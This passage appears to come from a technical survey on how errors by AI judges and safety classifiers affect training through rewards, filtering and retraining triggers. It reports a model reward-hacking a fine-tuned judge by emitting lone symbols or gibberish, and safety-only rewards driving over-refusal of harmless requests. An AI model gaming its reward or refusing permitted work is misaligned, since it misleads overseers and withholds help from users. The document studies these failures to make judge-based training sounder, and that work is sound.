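Large differences in a judge's accuracy affect training. Gupta and Joshi report results from VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that have a reference answer. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the trained model worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. The effect of judges between 81% and 92% is unknown, so neither figure is a precise threshold.

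If half of the test answers are wrong, an accuracy of 81% corresponds to a Youden's index of 0.62, well above the 0 expected by chance. Random errors at that rate should slow learning but not reverse it. The errors of those judges were probably systematic, which cannot be seen from accuracy alone.

Among better judges, accuracy is a much weaker predictor of how much the trained model improves. xVerify is a family of small models fine-tuned to compare an answer with the reference and output only a verdict. According to Gupta and Joshi, it is far more accurate than Math-Verify, a popular rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. This may be partly because a model can adapt to a rule. Models trained with Math-Verify learned to put their answers in the box format that it recognises, which removes many of its false alarms.

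A design that uses less compute keeps the rule and runs a model only when the rule flags an answer. *TinyV* does this with a model of 1.5 billion weights. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6% more time per training step, but the added model's miss rate is unpublished.

That miss rate matters because the combined system passes an answer if either part passes it, so the design works only if the model rarely passes wrong answers. Adding the model can only reduce false alarms and increase missed faults. With the MATH-500 rates above, and assuming independent errors, the combination would cut false alarms from 10.4% to 1.7% but raise missed faults from 0% to 33.6%. Youden's index would fall from 0.90 to 0.65.

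Huang and colleagues built the same kind of hybrid with a more careful judge. The hybrid marked about 3 percentage points fewer right answers as wrong than the rule alone did, and over 98% of the answers it passed were right. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They then fine-tuned the hybrid's language model on labelled verdicts to make it more accurate, and repeated the GRPO training.

| Judge during training | Right answers recovered from the rule's flags | Share of the added model's passes that were right | Trained model's average on six mathematics tests |
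|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rule and untuned model | 49% | 68% | 57.3 |
| Rule and fine-tuned model | 62% | 73% | 55.6 |

The original Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.0, so the rule alone accounts for most of the improvement. The untuned hybrid added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. Its advantage was larger on general science, at 3.6 points, where the rule had wrongly flagged 53% of correct answers. This suggests that the hybrid's gain came from removing false alarms.

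The fine-tuned judge was better on both measures of accuracy, but the model trained with it did almost no better than the one trained with the rule. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long strings of gibberish, which the judge marked as correct. The score of 55.6 comes from the best point in the run, before performance collapsed.

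The accuracy test did not reveal this weakness because it contained ordinary answers, and a model under training can produce very different ones. Huang and colleagues tested judges on 13 types of nonsense or manipulative answer. The fine-tuned judge accepted empty symbols as correct 29.5% of the time, while the larger version of xVerify did so 0.2% of the time. The researchers think xVerify is resistant partly because it does not write out its reasoning, so a misleading answer has less to influence. When they used it in training, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

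These attack tests don't fully predict training either. The untuned judge passed empty symbols 23.6% of the time, yet the model did not exploit this during training. Huang and colleagues suspect their model was too weak to find the trick, so the same judge might fail with a stronger one. Lower error rates can also be misleading when the errors follow a pattern. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker with a lower initial miss rate gave worse training results.

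### Judging against a list of criteria

Many medical and scientific questions have no single right answer to compare with. For these, engineers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A criterion might require an answer about iron supplements to mention stomach problems. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

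The criteria make the judge's task more specific, but weak judges still tend to give too much credit. Gupta and Joshi compared one weak judge with a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria that the answer had not met and missed 6.8% of those it had met. On scientific rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested how the instructions given to an AI judge affect training. In their standard set-up, the judge considers one criterion at a time, writes a critique and then answers true or false. They changed one part of this procedure at a time and used GRPO to train two small Qwen models, each with either a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, or a stronger one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The larger GPT-OSS-120B graded the results on four test sets. With two models and two judges,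 this gave 16 comparisons for each change.

| Change | Scores after training | Accuracy of the judge | Tied rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Higher in 10 of 16 | Lower in all 4 settings with the stronger judge, higher in 3 of 4 with the small one | Fewer in 8 of 8 |
| Verdict before the critique | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 | Best in 5 of 8 | No consistent change |
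| All criteria in one call | Higher in 6 of 16 | Lower in 7 of 8 | More in 7 of 8 |

The three formats in the second row are critique first, verdict first and verdict alone. Two answers to the same question tie when they get the same reward. Ties matter because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all have the same reward.

Ratings can distinguish between two answers that would both get a verdict of "true", which may explain why they often trained better models despite lower accuracy. The evidence that they train better models is modest. Ratings won 10 of 16 comparisons, but a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times out of 16 in about 23% of trials, and many of the score differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The advantage is clearer with the stronger judge, where ratings won 7 of 8 comparisons. The accuracy figures are also not strictly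 comparable, because a rating earns partial credit for being close and a true-or-false verdict doesn't.

Ties, where every answer in a group gets the same reward, can't be the whole explanation. In one medical run with the stronger judge, leaving out the critique raised the share of tied groups from 6.2% in the standard set-up to 38.8%. The model learns nothing from tied groups, but it still scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 in the standard set-up.

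Putting the verdict before the critique helped most with the small judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base a wrong verdict on it. Putting the verdict first also made the judges more likely to mark a criterion as met, whether or not it was, so they missed more faults even though training results improved.

In the factuality experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a model trained on ratings from 0 to 10 learned to write in styles that the judge preferred, which seems to conflict with the success of ratings here. Their judge rated a whole answer, whereas the judges here rated one criterion at a time, which leaves less room for style to influence the score. Zhang and colleagues also trained only small models, with up to 7 billion weights.

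The rubric judges gave more consistent gains when they only had to choose among answers. For each question, Zhang and colleagues sampled between 4 and 40 answers from an untrained model, and the judge picked the best. The chosen answer scored higher than a single sampled answer in all 32 comparisons, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 with 40. The final grader used the same rubrics as the judge, so these gains measure how well the judge applied the criteria, not whether the criteria were right.

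## Detecting unsafe outputs

Whether an output is unsafe depends on a policy that lists what the model must not produce, so the judge can misread the policy as well as the output. Where the policy is vague, people disagree about the right verdict, and it can be unclear whether the judge made an error.

### Why the right verdict is hard to define

Safety policies differ on what counts as unsafe, so a classifier setting that suits one policy can do worse under another. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a family of safety classifiers that label text safe, unsafe or controversial. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores for two public sets of user requests labelled under different policies. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe items caught. The largest model scored 91.4 on one set and 68.8 on the other when its "controversial" label counted as unsafe, and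 76.0 and 81.3 when that label counted as safe.

Even within one policy, context can change the verdict. In an example from *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot breaks a rule by explaining how to use a named person's social media posts without adding that this isn't legal advice. An exception waives the rule if the user faces a deadline and pressure from an editor, but the chatbot must then tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve.

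The benchmark pairs 1,000 conversations with policies of about 20 rules each, and the judge has to name every broken rule. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, got the exact list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent and in 35.3% when they included exceptions and conditions. When the policy used invented concepts, so that the judge couldn't rely on what it already knew, the figure was 12.9%. A judge that finds only one of three broken rules still flags the output, so its overall verdict is right more often than its list is.

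Judges that aren't given a detailed safety policy apply their own standards. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether replies from GPT-4o-mini were safe. The judges mostly agreed about violence and crime. But when the replies gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the others, judged most of them unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice.

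People also disagree, though less when the question is specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided whether a reply committed one specific violation from a written list. They agreed with each other 88.9% of the time and with an AI judge 86.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 between annotators and 0.71 between annotators and the judge. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators whether a reply was harmful, and kappa was 0.21. Their sample contained many borderline replies, which accounts for some of the gap.

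### What happens when the policy is reworded

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether judges give the same verdicts when a policy is rewritten without changing its meaning. They used 500 records of AI agents at work and changed only the policy. Some rewrites changed the sentence structure, some replaced words with others of equal force, and some moved exceptions from inside the rules to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning on six points, such as its scope and its burden of proof.

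A model can also give different verdicts on an identical prompt. To isolate the extra flips due to rewording, the researchers ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which those verdicts differed. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on all 500 records and the other judges on smaller samples.

| Judge | Differences between identical runs | Extra flips, all rewordings | Extra flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient | Policy Invariance Score |
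|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 0.03–0.41 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 0.54 |

The judges clearly responded to real changes in strictness. Of the 516 verdicts that flipped when the policy became more lenient, only one went from safe to unsafe. For every judge, the change in strictness flipped more than three times as many verdicts as any rewording did. The largest effect of rewording was 10.4%, when Gemini 3 Flash read a policy with altered sentence structure. Weng and colleagues' figures therefore don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones.

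Rewording still matters because it also changed verdicts on records where the right answer was clear. The four smaller judges had 2.7% to 6.5% extra flips on those records. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the test, had no extra flips across the full sample.

Weng and colleagues propose that developers publish a Judge Card for each judge. It records the judge's settings, the model version, the audit date and a Policy Invariance Score, along with the three components of that score:

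score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × extra flips + 0.3 × share of strictness flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of unreasonable flips)

An unreasonable flip occurs when a rewording with the same meaning reverses a judge's verdict on a clear case. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of flips were unreasonable, and these account for most of the points lost. This component does not subtract the differences between identical runs, so GPT-5.6-sol loses 0.46 points even though rewording the prompt produced these flips no more often than rerunning the same prompt did. The separate components are more informative than the total.

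The ranking also depends on the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording under the original policy but the most affected under another. An operator would therefore need to test the judge on the policy it will use.

The wording of the judge's prompt usually stays fixed in a training loop, so the judge may make the same wording-related mistake on similar outputs in every round, which is a systematic error. A stable judge isn't necessarily accurate, since one that is always wrong in the same way would get a perfect stability score.

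### Judges that ignore the policy

A judge may reach its verdict from a general idea of harm instead of the rules in its prompt. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking examples that broke a rule and deleting only that rule, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier built to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers reordered the rules.

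If an operator relaxes a policy, a judge like this may keep flagging what the policy now allows, and training will keep suppressing it.

### Error rates in both directions

Safety classifiers differ in which error they make more often. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 of them on 5,000 conversations in English and Chinese. Google's ShieldGemma models had far more false alarms than misses, while Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard had the reverse. The most balanced classifier on final responses, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of unsafe responses and flagged 14.8% of safe ones, for a Youden's index of 0.75. It did slightly worse on the reasoning that models write before they answer, missing 13.7% of unsafe cases and flagging 15.8% of safe ones.

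About 45% of the responses in this test were unsafe. Unsafe responses are rarer in ordinary traffic, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags there. Most of the labels came from a majority vote of three large models. The rates therefore measure disagreement with those models and don't count any mistake that the classifier and the majority share.

Lee and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful, against human labels. They treated a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 0.93. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. It was uncertain about 19.4% of all responses. Llama Guard 3, adjusted to be uncertain equally often, confidently passed 29 harmful responses. Jev had also confidently passed 15 of these, compared with about three expected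 if the two judges' errors were independent. A second classifier would therefore miss many of the same harmful responses.

The available figures are mostly for classifiers that judge the user's request, not the model's output. Harmless requests that look dangerous are a harder test for them than ordinary harmless requests. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a classifier that reads a model's activations flagged fewer than 1.5% of ordinary harmless requests on average. It flagged none in mathematics or programming but 3% to 6% in a set of general instructions.

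*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4.8% on harmless requests that contain words such as "kill", as in killing a computer process. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a lower rate for a later classifier. Some apparent false alarms may be correct flags. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a notable share of the false alarms in its error analysis involved requests whose "safe" label was debatable.

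### How false alarms teach refusal

A refusal is almost always safe, so a judge that checks only safety will nearly always pass it. Suppose the judge passes every refusal but wrongly flags a fraction *a* of good answers to harmless requests. If a pass gets a reward of 1 and a flag gets 0, a refusal gets 1 and a good answer averages 1 − *a*, so any false alarms make refusing the better choice.

GRPO has the same effect within a group. If a model gives three good answers and one refusal, and the judge wrongly flags one of the answers, the answers get rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the refusal gets 1. The refusal's advantage is then +0.58, while the three good answers average −0.19.

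*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard classified both its reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. The share of safe responses, as measured by WildGuard, rose from 64.7% to 100%, but refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless requests, even if it refused every harmful one.

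False alarms can't fully explain why the model refused harmless requests, because training used only harmful ones. The model probably learned to refuse harmful requests and then began refusing harmless ones too. A reward that also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals cut the refusal rate to 5.3%. WildGuard still rated 98.1% of the responses safe, but a larger Qwen model rated only 86.5% safe, compared with 99.7% for the safety-only reward.

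Developers have tried several ways to keep refusal from being the easiest option. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) had a language model grade responses and combined the grades using a set of rules. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a similar reward. For sensitive requests, it gives 0.5 for a safe response and 1.0 for one that answers. If the two scores are added, a good answer that the judge wrongly flags as unsafe still earns 1.0, while a refusal earns 0.5. An answer that really is unsafe would also earn 1.0.

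*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a later OpenAI method that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. A response with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, so a false alarm cancels the reward for a good answer. Refusals also get little reward because they are unhelpful. If an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and a refusal scores 0.2, answering gets more reward on average unless the judge gives more than about 78% of good answers a safety score of 0.

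Another approach is to use the safety judge only on harmful requests. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) and *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) both do this, and score responses to harmless requests for helpfulness. This keeps the safety judge from raising false alarms on answers to harmless requests, but someone has to label the requests in advance. In a live loop, a classifier would have to label them, and it would send some harmless requests to the safety judge because they look dangerous.

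### Measuring harmful answers and refusals together

Lee and colleagues measured both effects in models trained with GRPO. On harmful requests, the reward was 1 minus Jev's estimate of the probability that the response was harmful. On harmless and borderline requests, it was 1 minus the estimated probability that the response was a refusal. They also tried three variants. One converted the harm estimate to a pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5, one sent cases where Jev was uncertain to GPT-4o-mini, and one added a helpfulness score on requests that were not harmful. Each cell in the table below gives the results of two training runs.

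| Model and reward | Harmful requests fulfilled | Dangerous-looking harmless requests refused | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Pass or fail | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Probability, uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17.0%, 26.2% |
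| Probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

The probability reward reduced harmful answers in both models, but it made Qwen refuse far more harmless requests and Llama somewhat fewer. Runs that differed only in their random seed also had very different refusal rates, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

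The Llama runs that used GPT-4o-mini offer some evidence that false alarms cause refusals. GPT-4o-mini flagged 58% of the harmless responses in a human-labelled sample of Jev's uncertain cases. Training Llama with its verdicts roughly doubled refusals compared with the plain probability reward. These verdicts applied only to responses to harmful requests, so Llama must have generalized from them to refusing harmless requests. The same change had no consistent effect on Qwen.

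An easy test can also miss unnecessary refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming words, Llama trained with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts refused 8.0% and 5.2% of requests, while the original model refused 8.0%.

### How missed faults reward harmful answers

When the judge misses a harmful answer, the form of the reward determines how much that answer gets. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a response to which Jev assigns a 45% probability of harm gets 1, the same as a plain refusal. Under the probability reward, it gets 0.55, so the model can still increase its reward by giving safer responses.

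To see how this affected training, Lee and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as an outside check and measured the share of responses to harmful requests that it classified as unsafe but Jev confidently passed. In the two Llama runs with the probability reward, this share fell from 1.5% to 0.5% and from 1.7% to 1.3%. With the pass-or-fail reward, it rose from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. The pass-or-fail models still fulfilled fewer harmful requests on the standard test than the original model, so that test alone would not have revealed the increase. The rise was statistically significant only on medical and mental-health requests, and results from a different outside judge did not confirm that pattern.

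Qwen3Guard probably overstates how much harm Jev missed. People reviewed 60 responses from two other runs, all of which Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had marked unsafe or controversial. The final human label was harmful for only 13.3% of them. Across the whole review, ten responses that Jev had confidently passed had a final human label of harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. The two annotators never agreed that any of the ten was harmful, so some may be disagreements about the policy, which a stronger judge would not settle.

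## How base rates and thresholds decide what enters training

The number of wrong verdicts in a training set depends on both how often the model makes mistakes and how accurate the judge is. A judge's flags can be mostly right for a weak model but mostly wrong for a better one, even if the judge's error rates are the same for both.

### What the flagged and passed sets contain

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are bad. The judge has a miss rate, m, of 10% and a false-alarm rate, a, of 5%.

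| | Bad | Good | Total | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 | 26.9% |
| Passed | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 | 0.2% |

For any fault rate f, the shares are:

bad share of the flagged set (its precision) = f(1 − m) ÷ [f(1 − m) + (1 − f)a]

bad share of the passed set = fm ÷ [fm + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

Epidemiologists use equivalent formulas for medical tests, as in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. If m is the judge's miss rate and a is its false-alarm rate, a flag multiplies the odds that an output is bad by (1 − m) ÷ a, which is 18 here. At a 2% fault rate, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 49 to 18 to 49, so most flags are still wrong. Most flags are right only if the fault rate is above 1 in 19, or 5.3%.

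If training works and the fault rate falls to 0.5%, the same judge flags 45 bad outputs and about 498 good ones, so only 8.3% of the flagged set is bad. The number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all the outputs were already good, but there are far fewer real faults to catch. Successful training therefore makes the next round's flagged data worse, although it improves the passed data, of which only about 0.05% is bad.

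Ordinary accuracy tests hide this problem because they contain many bad outputs. If half the outputs in a test set were bad, 95% of this judge's flags would be right.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect with a simple detector that looks for economic announcements in stock-index prices. They could check every detection against official calendars. When every date they scanned had a real announcement, all of the detections were real. When about 10% of the dates did, only 18.3% of the detections were real. Averaging the detector's precision on two easier sets of dates would have given an estimate of 95.5%, while the formula predicted 17.7%.

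When AI judges check for hallucinated citations, the share of their flags that are correct also falls as hallucinations become rarer. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on references of which about 54% were hallucinated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of these and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the valid ones, so about 92% of its flags were correct. If only 2% of references were hallucinated, which the researchers consider realistic for conference submissions, about 16% of its flags would be correct. That was the best result among the 13 independent tools compared. NVIDIA's routing judge did only slightly better in real use, where 32 of its 140 flags (about 23%) were correct.

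### Which errors harm which route

In the worked example, the three training routes take in different numbers and kinds of wrong verdicts.

| Route | What enters training | Harmful error | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating passed outputs | 9,330 passed outputs | Missed faults | The model copies 20 bad outputs |
| Training against flagged outputs | 670 flagged outputs | False alarms | Training pushes down 490 good outputs and 180 bad ones |
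| Rewards | All 10,000 outputs | Both | Training rewards 20 bad outputs and penalises 490 good ones |

Imitation is the safest route when faults are rare, and it can work despite a fair number of bad examples. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares training on all of a teacher model's recorded attempts at computer tasks with training only on those that passed a verifier. Filtering raised the trained model's score from 56.0 to 56.4 on one set of tasks, and from 53.2 to 55.4 on a harder set where the verifier rejected about half the attempts. Both gains are within the reported spread of 2 to 3 points.

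Rewards use every verdict, so only 5.1% of the training signal in the example is wrong. But GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same verdict, which concentrates the errors in the remaining groups. With eight answers per prompt and independent faults and errors, about 43% of groups would contain both a pass and a flag. Two thirds of those mixed groups would contain no bad answer, so GRPO would learn only from false alarms in them. The share of mixed groups with no bad answer would be higher if the model's faults clustered on a few prompts.

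Little direct evidence shows which error harms rewards more. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares two model judges as the reward for programming. The smaller one rejected slightly fewer correct programs, but a larger share of the programs it passed were wrong, and it gave poorer training rewards. Each judge had only one training run, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two errors.

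### Choosing the threshold

If a judge scores how likely each output is to be bad, a higher cut-off gives fewer false alarms but more missed faults. The table shows the example judge at three cut-offs, assuming its scores for good and bad outputs follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Cut-off | m | a | Flagged set | Passed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36% | 0.5% | 176 outputs, 72% bad | 9,824 outputs, 0.74% bad |
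| Middle | 10% | 5% | 670 outputs, 27% bad | 9,330 outputs, 0.21% bad |
| Low | 1% | 27% | 2,885 outputs, 7% bad | 7,115 outputs, 0.03% bad |

Training the model to imitate unflagged outputs works best with the low cut-off. That cut-off discards 2,687 good outputs, but the model can usually generate more, and only two bad outputs enter the training data. Training the model against flagged outputs needs the high cut-off, because 93% of the outputs flagged at the low one are good.

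The best cut-off for rewards is less clear. A good output gets an average reward of 1 − a and a bad one gets m, so the gap between them is Youden's index. The gap is widest at the middle cut-off, at 0.85, compared with 0.72 at the low one and 0.63 at the high one. However, the high cut-off produces only 122 wrong verdicts, against 510 for the middle one, so it adds less noise when faults are rare.

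An operator who combines routes can use two cut-offs. The operator would train the model to imitate the 7,115 outputs below the lower cut-off and train it against the 176 above the higher one. The operator would leave out the remaining 2,709, of which about 71 are bad, or send them to a trusted check.

The choice between judges involves the same trade-off. The last two columns below apply the error rates from *HALLMARK* to a 2% fault rate.

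| Judge | Hallucinated citations caught | False alarms | Flagged set that is bad | Passed set that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | 0.6% |

Gemini's flags are the most reliable, so it would be the better judge for training against flagged citations. Claude would be better for choosing citations to imitate, because the citations it passes contain the smallest share of hallucinations, while those Gemini passes contain the largest.

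A judge that gives only verdicts also has a threshold, which depends on its instructions. When Kim and colleagues reworded the prompt, a single model's false-alarm rate moved by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. A small edit to the prompt can therefore change what enters training as much as a new cut-off would.

One way to set a threshold is to limit the more harmful error and then minimise the other. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes this for scientific problems where valid solutions are rare. The operator caps the share of valid solutions that the judge may reject, then filters out as many invalid ones as possible. For imitation training, the operator would instead cap the share of faulty examples that the judge may miss.

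### How selection skews topics and difficulty

The error rates so far are averages, and a judge may do much worse on some topics. Suppose the example model answers employees' questions, half about leave and half about tax, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers about leave but 9% of those about tax. The average is still 5%. The good answers that pass stay close to balanced, with 52% about leave. But 441 of the 490 false alarms are about tax, so training against flagged outputs would mostly penalize good answers about tax.

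If the judge flags every answer on a topic, the model can't learn that topic from rewards. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* notes that training in this case can at best plateau, because there is no useful signal.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) explains that losing relevant items at random mainly makes estimates less precise, while losing them non-randomly can leave a training set that no longer represents the original population.

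Selecting by difficulty can change the topics too. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes keeping only the mathematics problems that a 32-billion-weight judge model seldom passed. The remaining 6,702 problems had more abstract subjects, such as manifolds and field theory, and less routine calculus. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) points out that GRPO also selects by difficulty. GRPO learns only from groups with mixed verdicts, so it effectively trains on problems of intermediate difficulty. False alarms tend to concentrate on hard problems, so they can make those problems look harder than they are and change which prompts GRPO learns from.

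### When the measured fault rate starts the training

Some loops start a training run when the judge's flags become too frequent. The share of outputs that the judge flags is (1 − m) times the fault rate plus a times the share of good outputs, which simplifies to:

measured rate = a + (1 − a − m) × true rate

The example judge reports a true rate of 2% as 5% + 0.85 × 2% = 6.7%, and it reports 5% even for a faultless model. If the limit is 4%, the trigger will fire after every batch, however good the model becomes.

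Under this formula, improvement is also hard to see. When the true rate falls by three quarters, from 2% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias reverses direction at a certain true fault rate. For this judge that rate is one third, above which the measured rate is too low.

A trigger that counts failures has a similar problem, because false alarms add to the count. *AgentTune* (2026) describes software that flags an agent's runs when they score below a judge threshold, turns them into training examples, and retrains when any of six conditions is met. One condition is that the stored failures reach a set number. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of good runs, a faultless agent would accumulate about 50 false failures per 1,000 runs and eventually reach any set number, unless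 later checks removed them.

Triggering retraining on a relative drop avoids retraining constantly. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce risk management system that starts retraining when the seven-day average of its acceptance rate falls 5% below the level where it settled after the last update. If an operator applied this rule to the example judge's pass rate, a constant false-alarm rate would not trigger retraining. But the pass rate would have to fall from 93.3% to 88.6%, which happens only when the true fault rate rises from 2% to about 7.5%.

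### Correcting the measured rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the operator can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − m)

In the example, (6.7% − 5%) ÷ 0.85 gives 2%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

The correction matters most when the measured rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviews of a paper made the same criticism. The judge caught 87.1% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of non-matching pairs. With those rates, a measured match rate of 6% is corrected to 3.3%, and one of 20% stays at 20%.

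*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels a sample of Pinterest's content every day. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, and applies the correction only once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the false-alarm rate is three quarters of the measured rate. Because false alarms push a low rate upwards, staff check any sudden rise before accepting it. They rerun the labelling and send experts the flagged items that most influence the measured rate.

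The correction can fail in several ways.

When the judge is barely better than chance, Youden's index is close to zero. The formula divides by this index, so a small value magnifies every error in the other numbers. If the judge flags good and bad outputs at the same rate, the index is zero and the formula gives no answer.

**The false-alarm rate is uncertain.** If people label 500 good outputs to estimate the example judge's false-alarm rate, the estimate could easily be 4% or 6% instead of 5%. The corrected fault rate would then be 3.1% or 0.8%, and an estimate of 7% would make it negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates were negative, and one of the judge's error rates for film recommendations rested on only three labelled examples.

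Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the fault rate changes, as long as m and a stay the same. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that m and a can differ greatly between the models being judged. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, its Youden's index was 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 21.8 points behind. A training loop creates a new model every round, so an operator who measures the judge's error rates once and reuses them takes the same risk.

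Another method, PPI++, makes an estimate from human labels on the current model's outputs and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, though its 13.7-point margin was too large. PPI++ relies less on the judge when the judge is poor, but it needs new human labels for each model.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. When the measured rate is zero, the correction can only return zero or less. In a set of 220 conversations, the check's AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the developers had not connected its assessments to the final verdict, which depended only on crashes and a few fixed tests.

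### What people miss when they review only flagged outputs

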